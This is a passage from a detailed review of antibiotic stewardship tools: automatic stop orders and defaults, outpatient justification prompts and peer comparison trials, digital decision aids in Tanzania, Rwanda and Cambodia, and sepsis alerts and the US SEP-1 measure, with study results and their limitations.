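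*Carbapenem-Sparing Antimicrobial Stewardship in Internal Medicine* (Di Girolamo, Mearelli and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 patients treated under the new system with 40 treated in the previous two months. Median treatment duration fell from about nine days to six, and the share of patients off antibiotics by day seven rose from 45.0% to 81.6%. Average use of the restricted drugs fell from 10.0 to 5.9 defined daily doses per patient. Doctors started a carbapenem at least as often as before, so the reduction came from shorter courses.

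Nearly half of the patients under the new system had stopped by day five, before the limit could apply. The pharmacists' reviews may therefore have mattered more than the limit, or doctors may have stopped early because they knew the limit was coming. Urinary infections, which often need less treatment than infections elsewhere, were also more common under the new system (35% of patients, compared with 13% before). Deaths, relapses and readmissions did not differ significantly, but a study of 78 patients could have missed a serious harm.

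### Lapses, reflex renewals and outdated defaults

If doctors forget to renew an order that stops automatically, an infection can go untreated. An order placed on Thursday evening with a 72-hour limit expires on Sunday evening, when the doctor covering the ward may never have met the patient. Even a planned handover can delay a dose, as it did for some patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. Software can warn the team before an order expires and exempt patients who are likely to need long courses, much as the reminders in Tokyo excluded haematology and transplant surgery.

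If renewal is very easy, doctors may do it without thinking. One doctor in Los Angeles, sure that a patient still needed vancomycin, described the response as "let me just click". The doctor may well have been right, but the note required only a statement that the drug was necessary, so the record could not show whether a doctor had thought about the renewal.

A default can also preserve outdated advice. *Reduced Antibiotic Duration Defaults in Outpatient Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (Newman, Stiefel and colleagues, 2021) describes US veterans' clinics whose order sets supplied five antibiotics for longer than current guidelines advised, until stewards shortened the durations. Convenience makes prescribers as likely to follow a bad default as a good one, as Austin Health found when its approval software doubled the dose of ceftriaxone for pneumonia.

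The right duration for one group may be wrong for another. Infection Control Today's *Reducing Duration of Antibiotics Does More Harm Than Good* (2016) reports a trial in which children under two with ear infections did worse on a shortened course, with no reduction in resistance or side effects. In the paediatric network that promoted short courses for older children, the share of under-twos given a short course also rose, by 1.8%. Setting the default by age avoids much of this problem, but someone still has to update the rule when the evidence changes.

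### When a default leaves the decision to the doctor

A default respects a doctor's judgement better than a block does if the doctor can see it, knows roughly why it is there and can change it quickly. The five-day discharge supply largely meets these conditions, and doctors evidently felt free to prescribe more. Trieste's seven-day limit is closer to an approval requirement that applies a week into treatment. That may be a better time to require approval than at the start, since culture results are usually back, but a doctor who wants to continue still needs someone else's agreement.

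It also matters whether the default makes the patient worse off. Treating an older child's ear infection for five days instead of ten appears to do no harm, so the child and the public both benefit. But a hospital might try to slow resistance by preselecting a course slightly shorter than the patient's interests alone would justify. A doctor who accepted it without knowing this would unknowingly restrict the patient's treatment for the sake of a shared good, and neither doctor nor patient would have any reason to object. A block is more irritating, but the doctor knows that a rule exists and can argue for an exception. A short explanation beside the preselected number, including any weight given to future patients, would make a default equally open to challenge.

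## Justification prompts and suggested alternatives in outpatient care, 2011 to 2026

Most of the software described so far runs in hospitals, where stewards can review an order the next day. A clinic doctor may have only a few minutes with a coughing patient and no stewardship team to consult. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) reported in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* that coughs, colds and similar infections accounted for about 10% of outpatient visits in the United States and 44% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions. Viruses cause the vast majority of these infections in adults.

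Teaching doctors the guidelines had typically reduced prescribing by only about 10%, so Persell and colleagues suspected that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Doctors also feel pressure from patients who expect a prescription. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* reports that patients were more likely to give a doctor five stars after receiving an antibiotic. But five-star ratings were also more likely after a longer visit or a prescription for something else, so some patients may have wanted attention or relief rather than an antibiotic.

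### What the clinician sees

Persell and colleagues designed two prompts for the electronic record. One, called *suggested alternatives*, appears when a doctor enters a diagnosis such as acute bronchitis. It shows an order set of prescription and over-the-counter alternatives to antibiotics for treating the symptoms, with leaflets to print for the patient.

Under *accountable justification*, an alert appears when the doctor orders an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses. It summarises the guideline and prompts a doctor who still wants to prescribe to tick a box and type a reason. It also states that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can read it. Unless the doctor types a reason or cancels the order, the record will show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

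The justification prompt is a soft stop, because the doctor can prescribe the drug whatever they type. Unlike at the Sydney hospital, a false reason doesn't give the doctor access to the drug, though it may look better than a blank. The software suppresses the alert for patients with conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, because the guidelines may not apply to them.

The researchers paired the prompts with *peer comparison*, a regular email that tells clinicians how often they prescribe antibiotics for infections that don't need them. The 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates were told "You are a top performer". The others were told that they were not top performers and were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics. The email compares clinicians with the best performers, not the average, because people who learn they are already better than average can start making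 less effort.

### The trial in Boston and Los Angeles

Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested all three measures with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices. They randomised whole practices, which reduces the chance of clinicians in the control group picking up habits from colleagues who receive the prompts. They assigned each measure independently, producing eight combinations, from no measures to all three. This factorial design let a single trial test each measure on about half of the clinicians. It works best if the measures don't strengthen or weaken one another, and the researchers found no significant interactions between them.

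All clinicians, including the controls, received education on the guidelines. The measures then ran for 18 months, starting between November 2011 and October 2012. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions at visits for influenza, acute bronchitis and non-specific upper respiratory infections such as colds. They compared 16,959 of these visits with 14,753 from the previous 18 months and adjusted for existing trends.

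| Practices | Visits with an antibiotic at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

In the trial, accountable justification and peer comparison both reduced prescribing by a statistically significant amount. The estimated reduction from suggested alternatives was almost as large as that from peer comparison but was not statistically significant, so their effect remains uncertain.

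Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the accountable justification group and by 11 points in the control group, which received no prompts or emails, so the prompt itself probably accounts for about seven points of the drop. In a commentary on the trial, AAFP, the American family doctors' association, attributes the controls' improvement to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. The education and a longer-term decline in prescribing may also have contributed.

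### The pilot, and the year after the prompts ended

An earlier pilot gives more support to an observer effect. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to the same eight combinations. Over the year, prescribing for infections that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, but none of the three measures had a significant effect. Among ten doctors at the clinic who had not joined the study, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%.

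Joining the study therefore seems to have mattered more than any particular prompt. Participants completed a short course, received up to $300 a month and knew researchers were counting their prescriptions. They had also volunteered, so they may have been more willing to change than their colleagues. The pilot was too small to rule out a useful effect from the prompts. Participants wrote only 46 of these prescriptions during the year, which left little to reduce. The odds ratio for accountable justification was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of an antibiotic or more than doubled them.

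Linder and colleagues followed the practices in the larger trial for a year after the measures ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports their results, which cover 7,489 visits. The follow-up's starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final figures.

| Practices | Visits with an antibiotic when the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
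| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After the prompts stopped, the gap between accountable justification and the controls shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. Only peer comparison still had a significantly lower rate than the controls. Linder and colleagues suggested that clinicians may have noticed at once that the prompts were gone, while the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image. They advised institutions to keep such measures in place long term.

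Prescribing in the control group continued to fall after the trial. If the earlier fall had come entirely from clinicians feeling observed, prescribing might have risen again. A longer downward trend probably explains some of the fall.

### Reputation, reflection or effort

The justification prompt could work by reminding the doctor of the guideline, by exposing the decision to colleagues, or by making prescribing slightly more work, so that not prescribing becomes the default. The prompt in the trial did all three, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

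The extra work of entering a reason is unlikely to explain much of the drop in prescribing. A doctor could leave the reason blank and still prescribe, so the added effort was small. Peer comparison reduced prescribing by a similar amount without adding any work to an order.

Having to type a reason may make doctors reconsider a prescription. Most of the reduction in prescribing faded within a year after the prompt was removed, which suggests that doctors learned little that lasted. The prompt may still have made them pause each time it appeared, as the vancomycin note did for some doctors in Los Angeles.

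Concern for reputation fits more of the evidence. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines* (2020) describes two measures that relied on it without changing the ordering software. In one trial, clinicians displayed a waiting-room poster pledging to avoid inappropriate antibiotics, and their inappropriate prescribing fell by 19.7 percentage points relative to controls (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 33.4). In another, general practitioners with high prescribing rates received a letter in the name of England's chief medical officer comparing them with other local practices, and antibiotic use fell.

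Peer comparison can work without colleagues seeing the results, however. Debra Goff, a stewardship pharmacist at Ohio State University who was not involved in the trial, told CIDRAP that the effect of peer comparison lasted because doctors are competitive and "public shaming works". But the emails went to the clinicians themselves, so the shame was mostly private. The effect of a justification in the record depends more on whether doctors expect colleagues to read it.

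### Changing the diagnosis instead of the treatment

A doctor could avoid the prompt by recording a cold as sinusitis, which sometimes calls for an antibiotic. Prescribing for colds would then appear to improve while patients received as many antibiotics as before. Some hospital doctors got around restrictions with this kind of relabelling.

Persell and colleagues checked whether clinicians in the pilot were relabelling colds, bronchitis and influenza as sinusitis or sore throat, and found no sign of it. Colds, bronchitis and influenza rose from 26.0% of respiratory visits to 28.7%, while sinusitis and sore throat fell from 24.9% to 24.3%. Relabelling would have lowered the first share and raised the second. Antibiotic prescribing across all respiratory visits also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%, which relabelling alone could not have caused.

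The pilot is a weak test of how doctors respond to the prompts because prescribing at the clinic fell with or without them. The larger trial made relabelling a diagnosis less useful for avoiding prompts. Its protocol lists sinusitis, sore throat and cough among the diagnoses that trigger decision support, so a doctor who switched to one of these could still have seen a prompt.

Differences in diagnosis can also distort comparisons even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. In a study of 449,630 children's visits for respiratory infections, described in the urgent care journal JUCM, clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 34.6% of telemedicine visits and 46.8% of in-person visits, yet they followed guidelines about equally often (85.5% and 86.2%). They recorded more viral diagnoses by telemedicine (66.9% compared with 55.6%). Because a recorded diagnosis may be wrong, a clinic that wants to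 detect relabelling should also track antibiotic prescribing across all respiratory visits.

### Later tests of prompts and feedback

The evidence for the two prompts comes from very few studies. A 2020 review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, found only the Chicago pilot and the larger trial, both by the same American research group. Several later studies tested peer comparison instead.

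One study took place at Doctor on Demand, a telemedicine company. Children's National's *Interventions stem antibiotic prescribing rates in telemedicine* reports that antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory infections fell from 15% to 8% among doctors who received education and feedback on their own rates, and from 18% to 13% among those who received education alone. Feedback added about two percentage points to the reduction. The company kept the figures on its doctors' dashboards after the study. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, has described a larger trial at Teladoc, another telemedicine company. That trial assigned clinicians to nine combinations of feedback and prompts aimed at doctors and patients.

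*Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting* (2025) reports that a program built around peer comparison cut inappropriate prescriptions by 14.9 percentage points at three busy rural urgent care clinics. The program included other behavioural measures, so the peer comparison emails or reports may account for only part of the reduction.

Peer comparison was less effective in a hospital setting. In *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026) studied 169 hospital doctors who received feedback on their orders for certain broad-spectrum antibiotics, and found no detectable effect after accounting for changes already under way. This may be because the right prescribing rate is harder to define in a hospital. A clinic doctor should almost never prescribe an antibiotic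 for a cold, but some hospital patients need a broad-spectrum drug, so a doctor with a high rate can attribute it to having sicker patients.

### Tools that guide the whole consultation

A justification prompt appears after the doctor has made a diagnosis. In many low-income countries, nurses or clinical officers with two or three years of training treat most sick children, often without tests that help distinguish viral from bacterial infections. ePOCT+, a tablet program, therefore guides the consultation from the beginning. It shows the health worker which symptoms and signs to check and when to run a test, then proposes a diagnosis and treatment. The health worker can reject the advice. One test measures C-reactive protein, which rises in the blood with inflammation and tends to be highest in bacterial infections.

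In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomised 40 health facilities in Tanzania to the ePOCT+ algorithm or usual care. Children received antibiotics at 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 57.6). After a week, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual care group were still unwell or had needed unplanned hospital care.

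These figures leave out the roughly one in four consultations at the ePOCT+ facilities in which health workers did not complete the program. When Tan and colleagues assumed that every child without a completed record had received an antibiotic, the difference was still 34.2 points. The health workers also reported their own prescriptions, which could have exaggerated the difference. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (2026) describes a smaller study within the project, in which outside observers watched 225 consultations in each group. They recorded antibiotics in 37.3% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without. Both rates were higher than the self-reported ones, but the gap remained large. Health workers with ePOCT+ also checked 46% of the important symptoms and signs, compared with 26% under usual care.

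*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reduction in prescribing in Rwanda, from 70.5% to 24.5%. The study did not randomise its 32 health centres, so differences between the groups may explain some of the result. Prescribing stayed between 25% and 40% over ten months of use.

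In both countries, ePOCT+ came with regular mentoring and with dashboards that let facilities compare their antibiotic prescribing, a form of peer comparison. The studies therefore cannot show how much the software would achieve alone.

A trial in Cambodia tested a similar tool with much less support. Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, randomised 30 health centres that treated 4,752 adults and children with fever. The tool also used a C-reactive protein test and a blood oxygen measurement. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients with the tool and 60.5% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

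The result is less conclusive than the number of patients suggests. Prescribing varied enormously between centres, from none of the patients at one to 95.7% at another, so each additional patient from the same centre added little information. Researchers measure this clustering with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if patients at the same centre are no more alike than other patients and 1 if they are identical. With m patients per centre, the usual approximation divides the total number of patients by

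1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The researchers had planned for an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.025 but found 0.43. With about 158 patients per centre, this reduced the effective sample size from the planned 960 or so independent patients to about 70. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference therefore runs from 24 percentage points less prescribing with the tool to 15 points more, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit.

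Much of the tool's possible benefit was lost because health workers often prescribed antibiotics when it advised none. It advised antibiotics for 813 of 2,324 patients, so the prescribing rate would have been 35% if health workers had always followed its advice. They withheld antibiotics from 198 of these 813 patients but prescribed them for 689 (45.6%) of the 1,511 for whom the tool advised none. Even when the C-reactive protein result was in the lowest range, 37.6% of patients got an antibiotic.

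Wynberg and colleagues encouraged health workers to use their own judgement, partly because close supervision would be hard to provide on a large scale. Staff received two days of training and occasional refreshers, but not the regular mentoring that accompanied ePOCT+. Including adults made the tool more complex, and health workers had little say in its design until the training workshop.

The health workers also had reason to doubt some of the tool's advice. They referred only 6.7% of the patients it recommended sending to hospital, with no apparent harm, and said that some of its danger signs flagged too many people. Health workers who learn to ignore a tool's referral advice may also trust its antibiotic advice less.

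## Sepsis alerts that press for immediate broad treatment, 2013 to 2026

Clinic prompts discourage antibiotics for patients who rarely need them. Sepsis alerts in emergency departments instead press staff to act quickly, often before anyone knows whether the patient has an infection, because a patient with sepsis may die if treatment comes late.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that makes organs fail. No single sign or laboratory result identifies it. In septic shock, the circulation fails too. According to *Sepsis Definitions*, a patient is in shock if, despite fluids, they need drugs to maintain their blood pressure and have high lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* puts mortality at about 10% in sepsis and over 40% in septic shock.

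Antibiotics control the infection but don't repair organs, so they help most before the damage becomes irreversible. Patients in shock are closest to that point. In 2006, Kumar and colleagues linked each untreated hour of septic shock to a 7.6% rise in mortality. Some later studies also found higher mortality with delay, while others found no link.

### Deadlines from New York, Medicare and the specialists

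After 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of undiagnosed sepsis, New York required hospitals, from May 1, 2013, to have evidence-based protocols for recognising and treating severe sepsis and to report on their performance (New York State Department of Health, *Overview & Case Reporting*). These rules, known as "Rory's Regulations", call for antibiotics within three hours (UPMC, 2019).

Seymour and colleagues studied 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals. ContagionLive's *Exploring the Impact of Rory's Regulations on Sepsis Patients* reports that 82.5% received a bundle of blood cultures, a lactate test and broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours. Each extra hour to complete the bundle was associated with 4% higher odds of death, according to UPMC. *Prehospital administration of broad‐spectrum antibiotics for sepsis patients* gives the same figure for each hour's delay in the antibiotics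 alone (95% confidence interval 3% to 6%).

If delay caused those deaths, an hour's delay would raise the risk of death more than twice as much in patients with shock as in those without it. A 4% increase in the odds of death turns a 10% risk into about 10.4%, or one more death among 280 patients, and a 40% risk into 40.9%, or one more among 106.

A larger study by Kahn and colleagues covered 1,012,410 sepsis admissions and compared New York with states without such rules. Kahn told Healio (2019) that the mandate "appears to have worked".

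In October 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older Americans, introduced a national measure called SEP-1. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) explain its rules in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. A patient counts as having severe sepsis once a note of suspected infection, a sign of organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a pulse above 90 and more than 20 breaths a minute, have all appeared within six hours. From the moment the last of these appears, called "time zero", staff have three hours to take blood cultures, measure lactate and give antibiotics. They must also give a large volume of fluid if blood pressure is low or lactate is very high. SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a hospital that gives the antibiotic on time but doesn't repeat a lactate test that came back high fails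 the case.

At first, hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 results. CMS's *FY 2024 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS) and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2023) announced that the measure would affect payment from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, CMS withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their scores. The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) lists the SEP-1 threshold as 59.7% of cases and the benchmark as 84.4%. The same group of safety measures includes *C. difficile* infection, so the program rewards hospitals both for giving antibiotics promptly and for avoiding one of their most serious side effects.

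CMS announced no change to SEP-1 in its summary of the following year's rule, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026). From fiscal 2030, CMS will also count readmissions after sepsis when it cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions.

Specialists set their own treatment deadlines through the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline. Its 2018 bundle applied a one-hour timeline to all patients, but the current advice sets separate time limits for different treatments and patients, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* describes.

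### From alert to order set

The simplest alerts add up points for abnormal vital signs. The 2026 edition of the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline (Prescott et al.) cites a comparison of such scores in 221,429 ambulance records. The best score, NEWS2, flagged 73.1% of the patients with sepsis, but only 6.5% of those it flagged had sepsis. A cut-off low enough to catch most cases will also flag many people with heart failure, bleeding or pain. Prediction models use more of the record, including laboratory results and other illnesses, and update the estimated risk as new data arrive.

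When the score crosses the cut-off, the software notifies a nurse or doctor, or summons a team to the bedside, which some hospitals call a "code sepsis". The alert often leads to an order set with cultures, lactate, fluids and a broad-spectrum antibiotic already ticked. The order set combines the decision about when to treat with the decision about how broadly to treat, although the deadline concerns only the timing. A doctor working to a deadline is also unlikely to change a default.

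### One patient, two alerts

Suppose a 68-year-old man with heart failure arrives short of breath. His pulse is 112, he is breathing 26 times a minute, and his lactate is slightly raised at 2.4. His blood pressure is normal and he has no fever. The X-ray shows haze at the base of both lungs, which could be pneumonia or fluid from his heart failure. He has never carried a resistant germ.

A doctor types "possible pneumonia" in a patient's notes. Together with the patient's pulse, breathing and lactate, this meets the SEP-1 definition and starts the three-hour clock, just as a firm diagnosis would. A sepsis alert opens an order set with piperacillin-tazobactam and vancomycin already ticked. When the doctor signs the order, the stewardship software classes piperacillin-tazobactam as restricted, prompts for a reason and suggests ceftriaxone.

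In several of the approval systems described earlier, such as those at Barnes-Jewish Hospital and Thong Nhat Hospital, the first dose of a sepsis order would go ahead because urgent treatment could start before review. But in 2005, Johns Hopkins required approval during the day even for urgent first doses. If a hospital accepts "sepsis" as an approved reason, an order set can fill it in and meet the stewardship software's requirement without any thought from the doctor.

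Sepsis alerts put immediate broad treatment first mainly because a missed dose could kill the patient, while one unnecessary dose adds only slightly to resistance. Hospitals also have to report missed sepsis deadlines, but SEP-1 does not penalise them for giving a broad-spectrum antibiotic to a man who has heart failure instead of sepsis. The first dose tends to lead to more, though, especially if a diuretic makes him feel better and the team credits the antibiotic.

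### Do earlier antibiotics save lives?

Prescott and colleagues combined 44 observational studies with two randomised trials. Patients treated earlier were less likely to die, most consistently in septic shock, but the confidence intervals were also compatible with no difference. Neither trial found that earlier treatment saved lives. In one, ambulance crews gave antibiotics 96 minutes sooner than the hospital would have, and the relative risk of death within 28 days was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.24). Only 8% of the comparison group died, so most patients were probably not sick enough to show much benefit, and the trials do not settle whether earlier treatment helps in septic shock.

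*Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* reports on 3,035 patients. After adjustment, those given antibiotics within an hour had 34% lower odds of death if they were in shock (1% to 56% lower) and 15% lower odds if they were not (36% lower to 15% higher). This fits the idea that speed matters most in shock, but the two ranges overlap too much to prove a difference.

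The main problem with such studies is confounding by severity. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, and those patients are the most likely to die anyway. Suppose timing makes no difference, and 30% of very sick patients die, compared with 5% of milder cases. If doctors treat 80 of 100 very sick patients within an hour but only 20 of 100 milder ones, 25% of the early group and 10% of the late group will die, so early treatment will appear to increase deaths.

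In Norway, *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* found that 13.6% of patients treated within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those treated after two to three hours. In Japan, *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis* also found the highest mortality among patients treated in the first hour, even after adjustment for risk. It is more likely that the adjustment missed some of the reasons doctors treated these patients quickly than that prompt antibiotics caused the additional deaths.

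Confounding can also exaggerate the benefit of giving antibiotics quickly. In *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients*, septic patients who arrived with only a vague decline in their condition waited a median of about five and a half hours for antibiotics, compared with about four hours for other septic patients, and 32.8% of them died in hospital, compared with 10.9% of the others. The delay may have contributed, but frail patients are both harder to diagnose and more likely to die.

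Rhee, Train and colleagues measured how much this kind of confounding affects SEP-1. Clinicians read the full charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Patients whose care met the measure had 40% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.60). Adjusting for age and other illnesses raised the ratio to 0.71, and adding severity raised it to 0.86. The apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers included details such as confusion, urgent bedside procedures and competing diagnoses (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.91).

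That interval is still wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. The study also provides little evidence about antibiotic timing by itself, because late antibiotics explained only 16.5% of the failures, while missing fluids explained 31.0%. For stewardship, the more striking result may be that 155 of the 590 patients (26%) met the definition that starts the clock but turned out to be ill mainly from something other than a bacterial infection.

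### What SEP-1 changed

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) evaluated the measure itself in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, which followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They identified patients by vital signs, laboratory results and blood culture orders instead of recorded diagnoses, because campaigns against sepsis lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if care does not improve.

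The share of admissions that ended in death or discharge to a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after. Hospital deaths fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospices rose by about as much, so counting only hospital deaths might have made SEP-1 look successful.

The share of patients given broad-spectrum drugs active against *Pseudomonas* rose from 27.7% at the start of the study to 40.4% at the end. It was already rising before SEP-1, and the researchers detected no change in level or trend when the measure began. However, the estimate for an immediate change was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 17% lower odds to more than double the odds. SEP-1 may have added to the rise, but the study provides no good evidence that it did.

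Hospitals can also improve their scores without changing treatment much. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomised 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model checked each sepsis case against SEP-1 at discharge, and physicians in one group promptly received feedback by email. The others heard only about cases in the small sample the hospital reports to CMS, and usually months later.

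Compliance was 82.9% with prompt feedback and 70.1% without it. Most of the gain came from the fluid requirement, which a physician can meet by documenting why a patient should have less fluid. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain the result. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial, with 301 patients, was too small to determine whether feedback affects mortality.

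### How well the alerts work

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a ready-made sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alert could help most when doctors have not given timely antibiotics, and the model flagged such patients in only 7% of sepsis cases. These figures describe the original version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

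TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. Adjusted hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among those whose alert was not. But every hospital in the study had the alert, so the study did not compare patients with and without it. Clinicians are also more likely to respond slowly to confusing cases, which are more dangerous, so the faster response may not explain the whole difference in mortality.

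Randomised evidence is scarcer. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial with 60,055 patients that introduced an electronic alert, staff education and feedback in stages. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% (7% to 23%). Patients without sepsis also benefited, so closer attention to patients who were getting worse probably explains part of the effect. In a smaller trial, an alert that also notified an emergency department pharmacist shortened the wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent a median of 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over four weeks.

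NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths. The evaluation was observational, so other changes in care may have helped. The case for alerting staff to a deteriorating patient is stronger than the case for any particular drug in the order set that follows the alert.

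### The dispute over SEP-1

Advocates of sepsis rules point to patients like Rory Staunton, whose illness nobody recognised in time. Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient organisation, defends SEP-1 as the only national measure of whether patients receive timely, evidence-based sepsis care. It wants CMS to keep SEP-1 alongside outcome measures, because a hospital can't tell from its death rate alone what went wrong. Advocates can also argue that waiting for proof is unreasonable. Prescott and colleagues doubt that large trials of antibiotic timing are feasible, partly for ethical reasons, and untreated patients in shock may die in the meantime.

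Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) reports that the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical societies objected when CMS tied its sepsis measure, SEP-1, to payment. Critics fear that SEP-1 encourages unnecessary broad-spectrum antibiotics, gives some patients too much fluid, and keeps clinicians focused on sepsis when the patient has another serious illness. The societies also wanted CMS to align its planned electronic sepsis measure with how the CDC tracks sepsis, partly to reduce the reporting burden, according to Brooks. The American Hospital Association called the bundle "well-intentioned but flawed".

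Both sides want fast treatment for septic shock. They disagree mainly about patients like the breathless man, who benefit less from speed and whose diagnosis is less certain. SEP-1 has no demonstrated effect on deaths nationally, and its critics have not shown that it caused the growth in broad-spectrum prescribing.

### Fast treatment with room for restraint

The guideline's own answer is to set the deadline by how sick the patient is and how likely an infection seems. Prescott and colleagues kept the 2021 limits:

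| Patient | Antibiotics |
|---|---|
| In shock, with sepsis at least possible | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate quickly, and treat within three hours if concern about infection persists |
| No shock, infection unlikely | Defer, and watch the patient closely |

An intensive care doctor told CHEST Physician, in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, that the 2026 guidelines had "backed off a bit" from the one-hour instruction. But the limits had been the same for five years, which suggests that many hospitals still follow the older rule.

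The breathless man has possible sepsis without shock, so the doctor can take up to three hours for an ultrasound of his heart and other tests. If these suggest heart failure and he improves on a diuretic, he may not need an antibiotic. SEP-1's three-hour limit also allows time for this, but a doctor who is still unsure near the deadline has an incentive to give a dose just to meet the measure. For hospitals that can't get such tests quickly, an expert panel cited in the guideline recommended treating without delay if concern persists.

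The 2026 edition also suggests covering a multidrug-resistant germ only in patients at high risk of it, for example because they have carried it before. It suggests leaving out drugs that kill anaerobes, bacteria that grow without oxygen, unless the patient has a risk factor such as an abdominal infection. Stewards can cite this advice against an order set that preselects piperacillin-tazobactam or a carbapenem for every patient, since these drugs kill anaerobes. If the man has pneumonia, ceftriaxone with azithromycin can start just as quickly. But the evidence for both suggestions is of very low certainty, and a patient in shock could be harmed more if the narrower choice fails.

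Rapid tests have not yet resolved the conflict. Several new blood tests sort patients by their risk of sepsis, but no study has shown that using them improves outcomes, and the guideline makes no recommendation on them. It advises against relying on procalcitonin, a protein that tends to rise in bacterial infection, to decide whether to start antibiotics, but suggests using it to help decide when to stop them. Tests for particular germs may help selected patients.

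In a study of 325 patients, blood cultures grew bacteria in 31.4% of cases when taken before antibiotics and in 19.4% when taken a median of 70 minutes afterwards. An order set that puts the culture before the drug therefore preserves information that stewards need later, but a difficult blood draw shouldn't delay treatment.

SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) calls for clinicians to keep looking for other diagnoses and to stop antibiotics if another cause seems likely. In an uncertain case, that review could happen the same day, well before the usual review at 48 to 72 hours. Software could prompt the early review when the heart scan is reported, and a pharmacist already notified by the sepsis alert could do it.

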